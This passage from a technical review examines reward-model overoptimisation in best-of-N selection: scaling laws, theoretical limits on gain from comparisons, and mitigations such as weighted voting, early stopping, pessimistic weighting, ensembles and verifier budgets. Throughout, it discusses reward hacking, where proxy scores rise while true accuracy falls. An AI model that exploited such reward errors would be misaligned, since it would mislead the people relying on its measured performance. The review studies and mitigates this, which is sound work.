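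Generator size mattered less. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both. This suggests that the best N depends mainly on the reward model, although the evidence covers only two generator sizes.

More comparisons raised gold rewards and reduced over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues report that α and β varied less regularly with data size than with model size. They give no formula for either coefficient in terms of the number of comparisons.

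With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly learned anything. Random guessing gives a validation loss of log 2, or 0.693. The loss was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave a loss of 0.684 and no improvement in gold reward, so the proxies needed more distinct comparisons rather than more training steps. Larger proxies needed nearly as many comparisons to pass this threshold, although they generally improved faster afterwards. The researchers warn that this result contradicts some of their other internal results and could be peculiar to their set-up.

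"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also tests whether reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to selection, regardless of model size and data size. If so, validation loss could replace both quantities in the scaling law. The paper reports weak evidence for this. An exact relationship would be surprising, because validation loss averages over ordinary pairs of answers, while best-of-N at large N depends on a few extreme scores.

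*WebGPT* reports a simpler measurement with human labels. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling its parameters raised it by only about 0.4%. A constant gain per doubling means accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, at least over the range tested. This accuracy measures how often the model picks the better of two answers, so it doesn't give the best N.

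### A limit from divergence and a limit from data

Aouad and colleagues study the problem theoretically, using a model with a large collection of possible responses. Each response has an independent gold reward drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, which is not the probability that it is correct. The training data consists of M comparisons, chosen before either the prompt or the rewards are known. A selection rule then uses the labels and the prompt to pick a relevant response.

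Let Δ be the average gain over μ, and let K now be a limit on how far selection may move the answers from the generator's usual ones. Then every selection rule satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof derives a separate limit from each of the two terms, and the smaller limit applies.

**The divergence limit.** A selection rule raises the average reward by returning good answers more often than the generator writes them, and K limits how much it can change these frequencies. If rewards follow a bell curve, the cheapest way to raise their average by Δ is to slide the whole curve to the right. This costs a divergence of Δ²/(2σ²). The cost cannot exceed K, so Δ is at most σ√(2K). Formally, the proof uses an inequality that holds for every positive number t,

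$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

and chooses the t that makes the right side smallest. The limit is fairly tight. At N = 100 it allows a gain of 2.69σ, and picking the true best of 100 gives 2.51σ on average.

**The data limit.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Because the rewards are independent, the labels carry no information about any other response, and picking one without data gains nothing on average. For a given prompt, only about 2pM of the compared responses are relevant. Even if the data gave their exact rewards, the rule could do no better than pick the best of them. The highest of n Gaussian rewards exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log n) on average. The 1 in the formula accounts for the option of picking a response with no data.

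With M = 10,000 labelled pairs and p = 0.01, about 200 of the compared responses are relevant, and the limit is 3.26σ. Labelling ten times as many pairs raises the limit only to 3.90σ, because the best of 2,000 draws from a normal distribution isn't much better than the best of 200.

### How close can a real rule get?

A limit is more useful if some rule comes close to it. To show that one does, Aouad and colleagues choose a fixed set of √(2M) responses and compare every pair. With 300,000 comparisons, the set has 774 members. If the labels are reliable, they give a complete ranking of the set, and the rule picks the highest-ranked response that is relevant to the prompt. The gain then grows like

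$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}.$$

This result has √M where the upper limit has M. Since log √M is half of log M, Aouad and colleagues describe the two results as within a factor of √2 of each other. That is right if M is enormous and p stays fixed, but the factor is larger for realistic values. At M = 300,000, it is about 1.6 with p = 0.1 and about 2.1 with p = 0.01.

Noisy labels eventually lead to the same formula. The rule ranks each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins, and errors average out as the set grows. The proof gives only a loose bound on how fast this happens. If the noise has the same scale as the spread of rewards, the bound on the lost reward drops below one standard deviation only when the set contains about 10³⁵ responses. The real loss is surely much smaller, but for noisy labels the theory gives a plausible shape for the curve and little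 guidance on its height at any practical set size.

### Matching N to the number of comparisons

The two limits suggest a rule for choosing N. If K is smaller than log(pM), more samples could still help. If K is larger, the data is the bottleneck. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow like log(pM). For best-of-N, K is close to log N − 1, so

$$\log N - 1 \approx \log(pM), \qquad\text{or}\qquad N \approx e\,pM \approx 2.7\,pM.$$

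In other words, N should grow in proportion to the amount of data. With p = 0.01:

| Comparisons | pM | Suggested N |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6 | about 15 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 270 |
| 300,000 | 3,000 | about 8,150 |

The constant 2.7 isn't reliable, because the theory determines only how fast N grows with M. Even that rate is uncertain, because the rule that N is proportional to M comes from the upper limit. The construction that achieves a guaranteed gain stops improving once K reaches log(p√(2M)), which makes N proportional to √M. With 500 times as much data, N would be 500 times as large under the first rule and about 22 times as large under the second.

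Nobody knows p for a real reward model either. Aouad and colleagues call p a stylised measure of how well preference data generalises from one prompt to another. A team could estimate the best N for one dataset by experiment, then use the rule to guess the best N for a larger dataset.

Aouad and colleagues warn that exceeding the budget risks over-optimisation, but their theorem doesn't predict a fall in gold reward. Their proof assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the labels. Maximising such an estimate over extra samples is wasteful but cannot lower the gold reward on average. Trained networks, however, can give high scores to answers unlike their training data, an effect that the formula of Gao and colleagues includes through β.

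The two laws can still agree about the peak. If α stays constant and the peak moves outwards as √log(pM), then

$$\beta = \frac{\alpha}{2\sqrt{\log(pM)}}, \qquad R(d^{*}) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\sqrt{\log(pM)}.$$

With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would reduce β by only 29%. A trend that weak would be hard to see in noisy estimates of β, which may partly explain why Gao and colleagues found no clean pattern. This is speculative, since their results don't show that α is independent of data size.

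Compute can limit N well before the reward model does, so a rule that calls for 8,000 samples is of little use to a team that can run only 64. *WebGPT* compared using a larger model with drawing more samples, at a fixed amount of compute per question. It selected best-of-4 for a model with 760 million parameters, best-of-16 for 13 billion and best-of-64 for 175 billion as efficient combinations.

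### The experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model from Nvidia. The proxies started from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, a 4-billion-parameter generator wrote 600 responses, which formed 300 separate pairs. The training sets ranged from 600 comparisons on 2 prompts to 300,000 comparisons on all 1,000.

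They evaluated each proxy on 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each, then fitted the peak gold rewards with a + b·f(M). They repeated the test with labels that followed the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of the preferences. They also replaced best-of-N with *exponential tilting*, which favours high-scoring responses without always taking the top one and serves as an idealised form of reinforcement learning. A selection of the R² values:

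| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noise-free, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, noise-free, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results rule out reward growth proportional to M or √M. Rewards rise much more slowly for every proxy size, with or without noise, and under both selection methods, which is useful to know when planning how many labels to buy.

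The case for √log M over log M is much weaker, since the two are indistinguishable for the smallest proxy. For the larger proxies √log M fits better, but its R² with noise-free labels and best-of-N falls from 0.992 for the smallest proxy to 0.989 and 0.972 for the larger ones. A better proxy should be closer to the ideal one in the theory, so R² might have been expected to rise instead.

The noisy results fit the theory loosely. By the earlier rule of thumb, random errors in 33.6% of labels leave each label with about 11% of its value. Under the law, cutting 300,000 labels to 11% reduces √log M by 9%. The true loss is probably smaller, because Bradley-Terry noise mostly reverses close decisions. Aouad and colleagues suggest that when labels are noisy, the predicted trend shows clearly only with larger datasets.

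### Five hundred times the data

As the number of comparisons M grows from 600 to 300,000, √log M rises about 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. Doubling M from there would add less than 3%. If the law holds, a team with a few hundred thousand comparisons has little to gain from collecting more of the same kind.

The reward itself need not rise by 40%, though, because the fit includes a free constant a. The theoretical limit also depends on p:

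| p | Limit at M = 600 | Limit at M = 300,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.77σ | 5.16σ | 37% |
| 0.01 | 2.26σ | 4.17σ | 84% |
| 0.001 | 1.26σ | 3.58σ | 185% |

The fit cannot determine which row is closest to reality. Even if the peak rewards followed the last row exactly, a + b√log M would fit ten of them with an R² of 0.999, because the free constants a and b can compensate for the effect of p. A high R² is therefore evidence that the peak reward grows slowly with M, but it doesn't provide an estimate of p, which is needed to calculate N from the rule.

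The largest N in the experiment, 8,192, gives K = 8.01. According to the theory, data remains the bottleneck at 300,000 comparisons only if log(1 + 2pM) is below 8.01, which requires p below about 0.005. With a larger p, the divergence limit would have flattened the theoretical curve before 300,000 comparisons. If results for the largest datasets would have continued to improve beyond 8,192 samples, the cap on N also lowered their measured peaks and made growth look slower than it is.

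### Does the experiment test the theory?

In the theory, a comparison gives information only about its two responses. The proxies in the experiment were not trained on the test prompts or any responses to them, so in the theory's terms they had no data on these responses. They still improved because networks learn general features of good answers. The theorem treats rewards as independent, so it can include this effect only through the stand-in p.

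The gain also depends on which pairs are compared. The proof of a guaranteed gain uses comparisons of every pair in a small set, but the experiment used each response in only one pair. If rewards were independent, these comparisons would reveal only which of two responses is better, and the better of two is on average 0.56σ above the mean. No selection rule could then gain more than 0.56σ on average, however many comparisons were made. A steady rise with M would therefore have to come from generalisation, and the theorem doesn't explain why generalisation should follow √log M.

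The number of prompts increased together with M, at 300 comparisons per prompt, so the same data could equally support a law in the number of prompts. Collecting 300,000 comparisons on two prompts would presumably produce a much worse reward model than collecting the same number on 1,000 prompts.

The Gaussian assumption seems less of a problem. Aouad and colleagues checked the gold scores for four test prompts and found skewness between −0.75 and −0.22, so low scores trail off further than high ones. The law still fitted reasonably well. However, four prompts are few, and if the upper tail ended sooner, the reward would stop growing at large M.

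In both studies, a reward model also supplied the gold rewards. Gao and colleagues caution that reward models may be substantially correlated with each other, so results could differ if humans supplied the gold rewards. They also point out that people sometimes prefer answers that only appear to be what they want, so even a reward model that imitates their labels perfectly could select answers they don't actually want. Neither experiment measures this effect.

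### Right-or-wrong answers

Does the law carry over to accuracy in mathematics? The upper limit does, in a weak form. Both halves of the proof need only the fact that rewards are no more spread out than a certain bell curve, and any reward between 0 and 1 satisfies this with σ = 0.5. The divergence limit becomes

$$S_N - S_1 \le \sqrt{K/2},$$

where S_N is the accuracy of best-of-N. But the right side reaches 1 at about 19 samples, after which the limit is useless because no improvement in accuracy can exceed 100 points. The data limit becomes useless when pM is only about 3.

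The guaranteed gain under Gaussian rewards doesn't carry over to right-or-wrong rewards. The Gaussian gain keeps growing because a larger set of known responses nearly always contains a slightly better one, but when answers are either right or wrong, knowing more correct answers is no better than knowing one. Even if a law like √log M described accuracy over some range, it would have to fail as accuracy approached coverage.

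Performance then depends on how often the reward model ranks a wrong answer first. Yano and colleagues showed that this depends on the upper tails of the model's scores. A law for average gold reward on chatbot prompts doesn't predict how much additional labels would improve those tails, if at all.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, offer a more suitable starting point, because their theory covers any reward with a fixed maximum. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on ordinary answers from the generator. If the maximum reward is 1, the shortfall of best-of-N against an ideal policy is at most about

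$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

C measures how much more often the ideal policy produces its answers than the generator does. The first term shrinks with N because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because the reward model's average squared error on selected answers can be up to N times the average over all sampled answers. Ignoring the logarithm, the sum is smallest when N is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3).

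For right-or-wrong problems, the ideal policy can simply be the generator restricted to its correct answers. It writes each of them 1/S₁ times as often as before, where S₁ is pass@1. Because this ratio is the same for every correct answer, a stronger theorem of Huang and colleagues applies, and the shortfall is at most about

$$e^{-S_1N}+\varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

The first term is close to the probability that no sample is correct. It falls so fast that the best N grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

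To compare these results with the rule of Aouad and colleagues, suppose that ε² falls in proportion to 1/M. This is common for simple statistical models but is only an assumption for neural networks. Suppose also that pass@1 is 10%, ε starts at 0.01 and the unknown constants equal 1, which makes the best N in the last formula about 50. With 500 times as many labels, a team that starts from N = 50 would get these recommendations:

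| Basis of the rule | Growth of N with M | New N |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian rewards (Aouad and colleagues) | M | 25,000 |
| Bounded rewards (Huang and colleagues) | about M^(1/3) | about 400 |
| Right-or-wrong rewards (Huang and colleagues) | about log M | about 80 |

The sample counts from these rules differ by a factor of 300. The last two rules come from worst-case guarantees, which allow the reward model's errors to fall where they do the most damage, so their sample counts are likely too low. With a reward model whose errors are less harmful, best-of-N could keep improving far beyond N = 80. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N loses about ε√N on some problems, but they constructed those problems to show this loss.

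On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy first improved with N and then declined, the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues described for graded rewards. They used the OASST reward model with several generators, and the proxy reward kept rising as accuracy fell. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports the same pattern on GSM8K for standard best-of-N. These curves don't show how the best N changes with more labels, because each uses a reward model that was already trained. Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of training problems but kept N at 100. Finding out which rule is closest for mathematics would require training verifiers on several amounts of data and measuring accuracy across the full range of N for each.

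## Selection rules that reduce the harm from reward errors

Plain best-of-N picks the answer with the highest reward score, so one badly overrated answer is enough to make it choose wrongly. Other selection rules use the same scores in ways that reduce this risk. Voting needs almost nothing extra, while other methods need labelled problems, additional reward models or more computation for checking.

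### Letting the answers vote

Suppose that a generator writes eight solutions to the kennel problem, whose answer is 147. The scores are invented:

| Final answer | Scores | Solutions | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 | 3 | 1.80 |
| 56 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 |

Best-of-8 returns 49 because the reward model scores one wrong solution too highly. Majority voting returns 56. *Weighted voting* returns 147. It adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

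With many samples, the total for an answer a, divided by N, approaches

$$\pi(a)\,\bar s(a),$$

where π(a) is the share of the generator's solutions that end in a, and s̄(a) is their average score. Weighted voting therefore depends on average scores, while best-of-N at large N depends on extreme ones. A wrong solution that the generator writes once in 10,000 attempts has almost no influence on a large vote, however high its score.

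Weighted voting can also reject a rare correct solution. Only about two of the 1,860 solutions to the earlier tan 100° problem were correct, yet best-of-N picked one of them. If the most common wrong answer had appeared 400 times, the correct answer would have needed an average score about 200 times as high to win a weighted vote.

Weighted voting also depends on the scale of the scores, whereas best-of-N uses only their order. If we cube every score in the table, best-of-8 still returns 49, but weighted voting now returns 49 too, by 0.73 to 0.68. If a reward model outputs negative numbers, we have to convert its scores before using them as weights, and the choice of conversion can change which answer wins.

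The measured benefits of weighted voting are small. Uesato and colleagues gained about one percentage point over plain best-of-N on GSM8K, but Lightman and colleagues found no noticeable improvement with their large PRM. Weighted voting can help only if the reward model's highest scores are less trustworthy than averages of its scores. Lightman and colleagues' PRM still chose well among 1,860 solutions, so voting probably had little to correct.

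Cobbe and colleagues tried a different combination, in which only the top-ranked solutions vote, with one vote each. The best number of voters was 3 to 5 with 100 solutions per problem and about 30 with 3,200. It grew more slowly than N, so the share of solutions with a vote fell from 3–5% to about 1%. Two data points are too few to establish a scaling law, but they suggest that a fixed number of voters is a poor choice if N may change.

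The earlier hypothetical reward model, whose scores for wrong answers have a 30% wider spread, shows why such a vote can work. With p = 0.1 and N = 1,000, plain best-of-N is right only 14% of the time, but the 30 highest-scoring solutions include about 6 correct ones and 24 wrong ones on average. The correct solutions all end in the same answer, so they usually win the vote unless a single wrong answer collects more than about a quarter of the wrong votes. That can easily happen if the reward model tends to score one particular mistake highly, and voting then gives little protection.

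Both kinds of vote work without extra samples or scoring, but they require final answers that a program can compare, so they don't directly apply to essays, proofs or general instructions.

### Stopping before the wrong answers take over

Yano and colleagues keep the best-of-N rule but try to stop sampling in time. Their turnover formula gives n*, the approximate number of samples at which the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one. It needs the mean and spread of the scores of correct and wrong answers, and at answering time nobody knows which answers are correct. They therefore estimate everything from the scores:

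1. Generate and score 32 answers.
2. Fit a mixture of two bell curves to the scores. Treat the group with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other group as the wrong ones.
3. If the lower group has the larger spread, calculate n* from the fitted values.
4. If n* is no larger than the number of answers so far, stop and return the highest-scoring answer. Otherwise, generate more answers and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

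For example, suppose the fitted means are 2 apart and the higher group has a spread of 1. If the lower group has a spread of 1.8, n* is about 23 and sampling stops at 32. If the lower group's spread is 1.6 instead, n* is about 260, so sampling goes on much longer.

The researchers tested this rule on the same stored responses. The table shows the results for a planned budget of 8,192 samples. "Hacking cases" are those where they found that accuracy declines, and the second-to-last column gives the highest accuracy that plain best-of-N reached in these cases at any N of 32 or more.

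| Reward model | All cases: plain, early stopping | Hacking cases: plain, early stopping | Hacking cases: plain at its best N | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3%, 37.3% | 3.7%, 7.9% | 16.3% | 28% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 37.5%, 37.6% | 17.9%, 20.0% | 26.1% | 21% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 39.5%, 39.4% | 4.9%, 8.6% | 16.2% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 34.3%, 35.0% | 5.7%, 11.6% | 19.0% | 32% |

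In the hacking cases, early stopping improves accuracy with all four reward models, but it recovers only a quarter to a half of the accuracy that plain best-of-N loses after its peak. The rule evidently stops too late in many cases, or not at all. Where accuracy keeps rising with N, early stopping brings no gain, as expected. Over all cases, the effects in these two groups nearly cancel for the Skywork models.

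Early stopping saves samples, but choosing a smaller N can also save a quarter of them with little loss of accuracy, because accuracy rises slowly at large N. Interpolation between the measured points suggests that plain best-of-N with the same average number of samples would score 0.1 to 0.2 points less than early stopping with the Skywork models and 0.9 points less with RM-RB2. With 512 planned samples, the difference is at most about 0.1 points.

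The weakest step is assuming that the higher-scoring group contains the correct answers. In 11% of cases, wrong answers had the higher average score. Most of these cases do no harm, because the group assumed to be wrong has the smaller spread and sampling continues as planned. But in 1.4% of all cases, the rule could stop sampling when more samples would have helped. Requiring the two means to be at least 1 apart reduces this to 0.4%, but also reduces the share of cases in which stopping should help from 71% to 57%. A fixed gap of 1 suits some reward models better than others because they score on very different scales.

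These percentages come from answers with known labels, and the fitted groups may not match the labels at all. If 1% of answers are correct, the first 100 samples will contain about one correct answer, so a mixture fitted to their scores will mostly describe two kinds of wrong answer.

The rule did compare well with five variants of another stopping method, from *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025). At an average budget of 64 samples, all six were within half a percentage point of each other. At 1,024 samples, the rule scored 33.9% and the best variant scored 32.2%.

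### Choosing N in advance

A team with labelled problems can instead measure accuracy at several values of N and use the best one. This requires no assumption about the shape of the score distributions. Khalaf and colleagues developed a more refined version, HedgeTune, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). According to Yano and colleagues, HedgeTune uses validation data to tune parameters for a particular dataset.

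However, using one N for a whole dataset is a compromise. With Skywork Qwen3-8B, reducing N from 8,192 to 256 would raise accuracy in the hacking cases from 4.9% to 16.2%, but it would lower the average over all cases from 39.5% to 36.4%. A team that tuned N on the average would therefore choose 8,192. The best N could also change with the generator, reward model or type of problem.

### Limiting the influence of a high score

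Huang and colleagues see a deeper problem with tuning N, which is that N does two jobs at once. It has to be large enough to find rare good answers and small enough to keep out rare overrated ones. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, leaves the first job to N and gives the second to a separate parameter β. If r̂(y) is the reward model's score for answer y, the answer gets the weight

$$w(y) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

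where λ is set so that the average weight of the N answers is 1. The method then goes through a set of sampled answers one by one, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one that it accepts. (In theory this is a second set of N answers. The experiments reused the first set to save computation.)

With a small β, only the highest-scoring answer has a positive weight, and the method is the same as best-of-N. With a very large β, all the weights are close to 1 and the choice is nearly random. For the eight kennel solutions, ignoring the chance that the method accepts none of them, the probabilities are:

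| β | Returns 49 | Returns 147 | Returns 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| 1 | 18% | 44% | 38% |

Selection is most likely to return the correct answer at β = 0.2. But if 49 had been correct, the same setting would have cut the chance of returning it from 100% to 39%, because it gives high scores less weight even when they are right.

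The protection comes from a cap on the weights. If scores lie between 0 and 1, λ cannot be below −β, because every weight would then exceed 1. No weight can therefore exceed 1 + 1/β. If the generator writes an overrated answer once in 10,000 attempts, the method with β = 0.2 would return it at most about 0.06% of the time, however large N is. Best-of-N with 10,000 samples would return it 63% of the time if it had the highest score.

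A cap of this kind also leads to a guarantee. With the reward model's error ε and the ratio C between the ideal policy and the generator defined as before, the *regret*, which is the shortfall in true reward against the ideal policy, is at most about

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from too little. They balance at β = ε/√C, where the whole expression is a small multiple of ε√C. Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

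Even with the best N, the regret bound for best-of-N shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's error, while the bound for the pessimistic method shrinks in proportion to ε. If ε became a thousand times smaller, the best-of-N bound would become a hundred times smaller and the pessimistic bound a thousand times smaller. The pessimistic method needs somewhat more samples to achieve this, in proportion to 1/ε instead of ε^(−2/3).

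For a fixed β, the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N, so drawing more samples beyond that point does not take accuracy below the guaranteed minimum. Accuracy that starts above this minimum may still decline towards it as N grows. Setting β well requires some idea of ε and C, which a team can only estimate, for example by trying several values of β on labelled problems.

Exponential tilting, which weights answers in proportion to e^(r̂/β), is a more familiar way to soften best-of-N, but it can multiply an answer's probability by as much as e^(1/β). For β = 0.05, that is a factor of 485 million, compared with 21 for the pessimistic method. The number of samples needed to approximate each distribution grows with these factors.

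For right-or-wrong problems the theory predicts only a modest advantage, because best-of-N with a well-chosen N already comes close to the best possible guarantee. The experiments agree. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, with 8,192 samples:

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
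|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| GEMMA-RM | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ARMO-RM | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 on GSM8K and 4 on MATH, so only the first result on GSM8K is a clear difference. There, the smallest of the four reward models made best-of-N worse than a single answer, and the pessimistic method reversed that loss. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers used the best β they found but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. A smaller N might also have avoided the loss.

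The right amount of caution may depend on how the scores are distributed. According to Yano and colleagues' summary of *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), trusting the highest score works when the scores have light tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare, but selection should be pessimistic when the tails are heavy. Yano and colleagues object that the tail of all the scores together isn't enough to decide how cautious to be. If correct answers have a heavier tail than incorrect ones, most of the highest scores belong to correct answers, and a cautious rule would discard good answers.

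### Combining several reward models

An *ensemble* scores each answer with several reward models and uses, for example, the average. This guards against errors that are peculiar to one model. If each of M models has an error with variance v, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the average has an error variance of

$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

Adding models shrinks only the second term. With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance by 40%, and an unlimited number would reduce it by 50%.

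Because the turnover point is so sensitive to the spread of the scores, even a partial reduction can matter a great deal. Take the invented reward model with a gap of 1 between the means and spreads of 1 for correct and 1.3 for wrong answers. The variance of wrong answers is 1.69, and suppose that the excess of 0.69 over correct answers consists of errors that an ensemble might average out:

| Share of the excess that the models have in common | Spread of wrong answers with five models | n* |
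|---|---|---|
| All | 1.30 | about 260 |
| Half | 1.19 | about 1.2 million |
| None | 1.07 | beyond any practical N |

In the middle row, the decline still exists in theory, but few teams would reach it. In the first row, the ensemble does not help. Models trained on the same labels, from the same base model, are likely to share many mistakes, such as a preference for long answers. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

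An ensemble of five models takes five times as much compute as a single model to score with, and usually to train. Scoring a finished solution in a single pass takes little compute compared with writing it, so the extra compute at answering time can be acceptable for ordinary reward models, but it is much harder to justify for verifiers that write out their checks.

### More solutions or more checks

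Averaging several written checks of the same solution reduces a generative verifier's random error, because a slip in one check is unlikely to recur in all of them. Averaging does not remove a misunderstanding that appears in every check, just as an ensemble cannot remove errors that its members share.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared written checks with extra solutions at equal cost. If a model writes S solutions and V checks of each, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the cost in units of one solution is

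$$S(1+\lambda V).$$

They set λ = 2 for verifiers fine-tuned to write checks, based on the maximum lengths they allowed. With 32 checks, each solution then takes 65 units of compute instead of 1.

This changes the verdict on generative verifiers. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both generator and fine-tuned verifier, best-of-N with 32 checks matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. At equal cost, majority voting was ahead until its accuracy levelled off at around 128 solutions. The verifier overtook it only at much larger budgets. The table gives the computation that the verifier needed, as a multiple of what voting used:

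| Model, used as generator and verifier | Problems | To match voting | To beat voting | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted only | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted only | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned verifier | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | nearly double |

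Most of the improvements are small for such large multiples, and they rest on few problems. The MATH results use 128 problems, so even if 1.7% means percentage points, it is about two problems. The gains were larger on hard problems, where the correct answer is often in the minority and extra votes help little. On the hardest level of MATH, the fine-tuned Llama verifier improved on voting by up to 30% in relative terms, and on AIME 2024, a competition set much harder than its training problems, it nearly doubled the success rate.

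Singhi and colleagues also asked how to divide a budget once checking is worthwhile. They sampled up to 128 solutions per MATH problem and up to 128 checks per solution, found the best combination at each budget B, and fitted power laws:

$$S_{\text{opt}} \propto B^{0.57}, \qquad V_{\text{opt}} \propto B^{0.39}.$$

A tenfold budget therefore calls for about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each. If the best split was 16 solutions with 8 checks each, the new split would be about 59 solutions with 20 checks each. The exponents sum to 0.96, close to the 1 that the budget formula implies when checks use most of the budget. The number of solutions should probably grow faster because extra solutions keep raising coverage, while extra checks of a solution soon repeat the same judgement.

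A better verifier could overtake voting with much less computation, since the fine-tuned Llama verifier needed as little as one-sixteenth of the computation that the same model needed without fine-tuning to reach the same accuracy. The experiments also leave out ordinary reward models, which use less computation because they score a solution in one pass. A team that already has a reward model would find it more useful to compare its plain scores, a vote weighted by those scores, and written checks of only the few highest-ranked solutions.

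## Generalisation to new problems, generators and subjects

A reward model's scores may carry no information when it has to score solutions unlike those it was trained on, because the problems are new or harder, the generator has changed, or the subject is different. A cautious selection rule can limit the damage from a few bad scores, but it can't help much if the scores are uninformative.

### Fresh exam questions

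Lightman and colleagues tested their large reward models on questions from recent exams. Three were AP exams, which American high-school students take after college-level courses, and the rest came from the AMC 10 and AMC 12, two mathematics competitions. The exams came out after OpenAI had compiled the pretraining data, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Each selector chose among 100 solutions per question:

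| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The totals resemble the results on MATH500, with the PRM well ahead of majority voting and the ORM slightly ahead. But the ORM's lead comes entirely from the AMC. It scored below majority voting on all three AP exams. Over the 150 AP questions, the ORM picked 8 or 9 fewer right answers than voting, while the PRM picked 10 more.

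One explanation is that the AP exams cover topics missing from the reward models' training problems. Both models were trained on competition problems from MATH, which stop at precalculus. The AMC questions are new but similar to those problems. Another explanation is that the AP questions are easier. Voting already gets 77% of them right, so a reward model has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose by overrating a wrong one. The ORM had the same trouble on the easiest MATH500 problems, where its accuracy slipped as N grew. The exam results can't separate these explanations, and a deficit of 8 or 9 questions could partly be chance.

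Lightman and colleagues conclude that the PRM can tolerate "a modest amount of distribution shift". That seems fair, but the table doesn't show that the ORM can too.

(The paper's text mentions 224 questions, but the counts in its table add up to 234. Weighting the rows by those counts reproduces the totals for the PRM and for voting, so 234 is probably right. The ORM's rows give 63.5% instead of 63.8%. Its chemistry score repeats its calculus score, which may be a copying slip: 70.0%, or 42 of 60 questions, would restore the total.)

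### Harder problems than those in training

Reliable labels are hardest to get for hard problems, so it would be convenient to train a reward model on easy ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) tried this within MATH by training PRMs on the part of PRM800K from the three easier difficulty levels and using them to weight votes on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that ordinary verifiers can generalise from easy problems to hard ones.

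They used their own generative verifiers to test a bigger jump, from grade-school word problems to competition problems. They trained a 9-billion-parameter verifier on GSM8K alone and had it choose among 32 solutions to each MATH500 problem. They report a rise in accuracy from 28% to 44.6%. The 28% appears to be the generator's accuracy with a single answer, since the best-of-N curves start there at N = 1. The 16.6-point gain therefore measures the benefit of drawing 32 solutions and selecting one, not this verifier's advantage over another.

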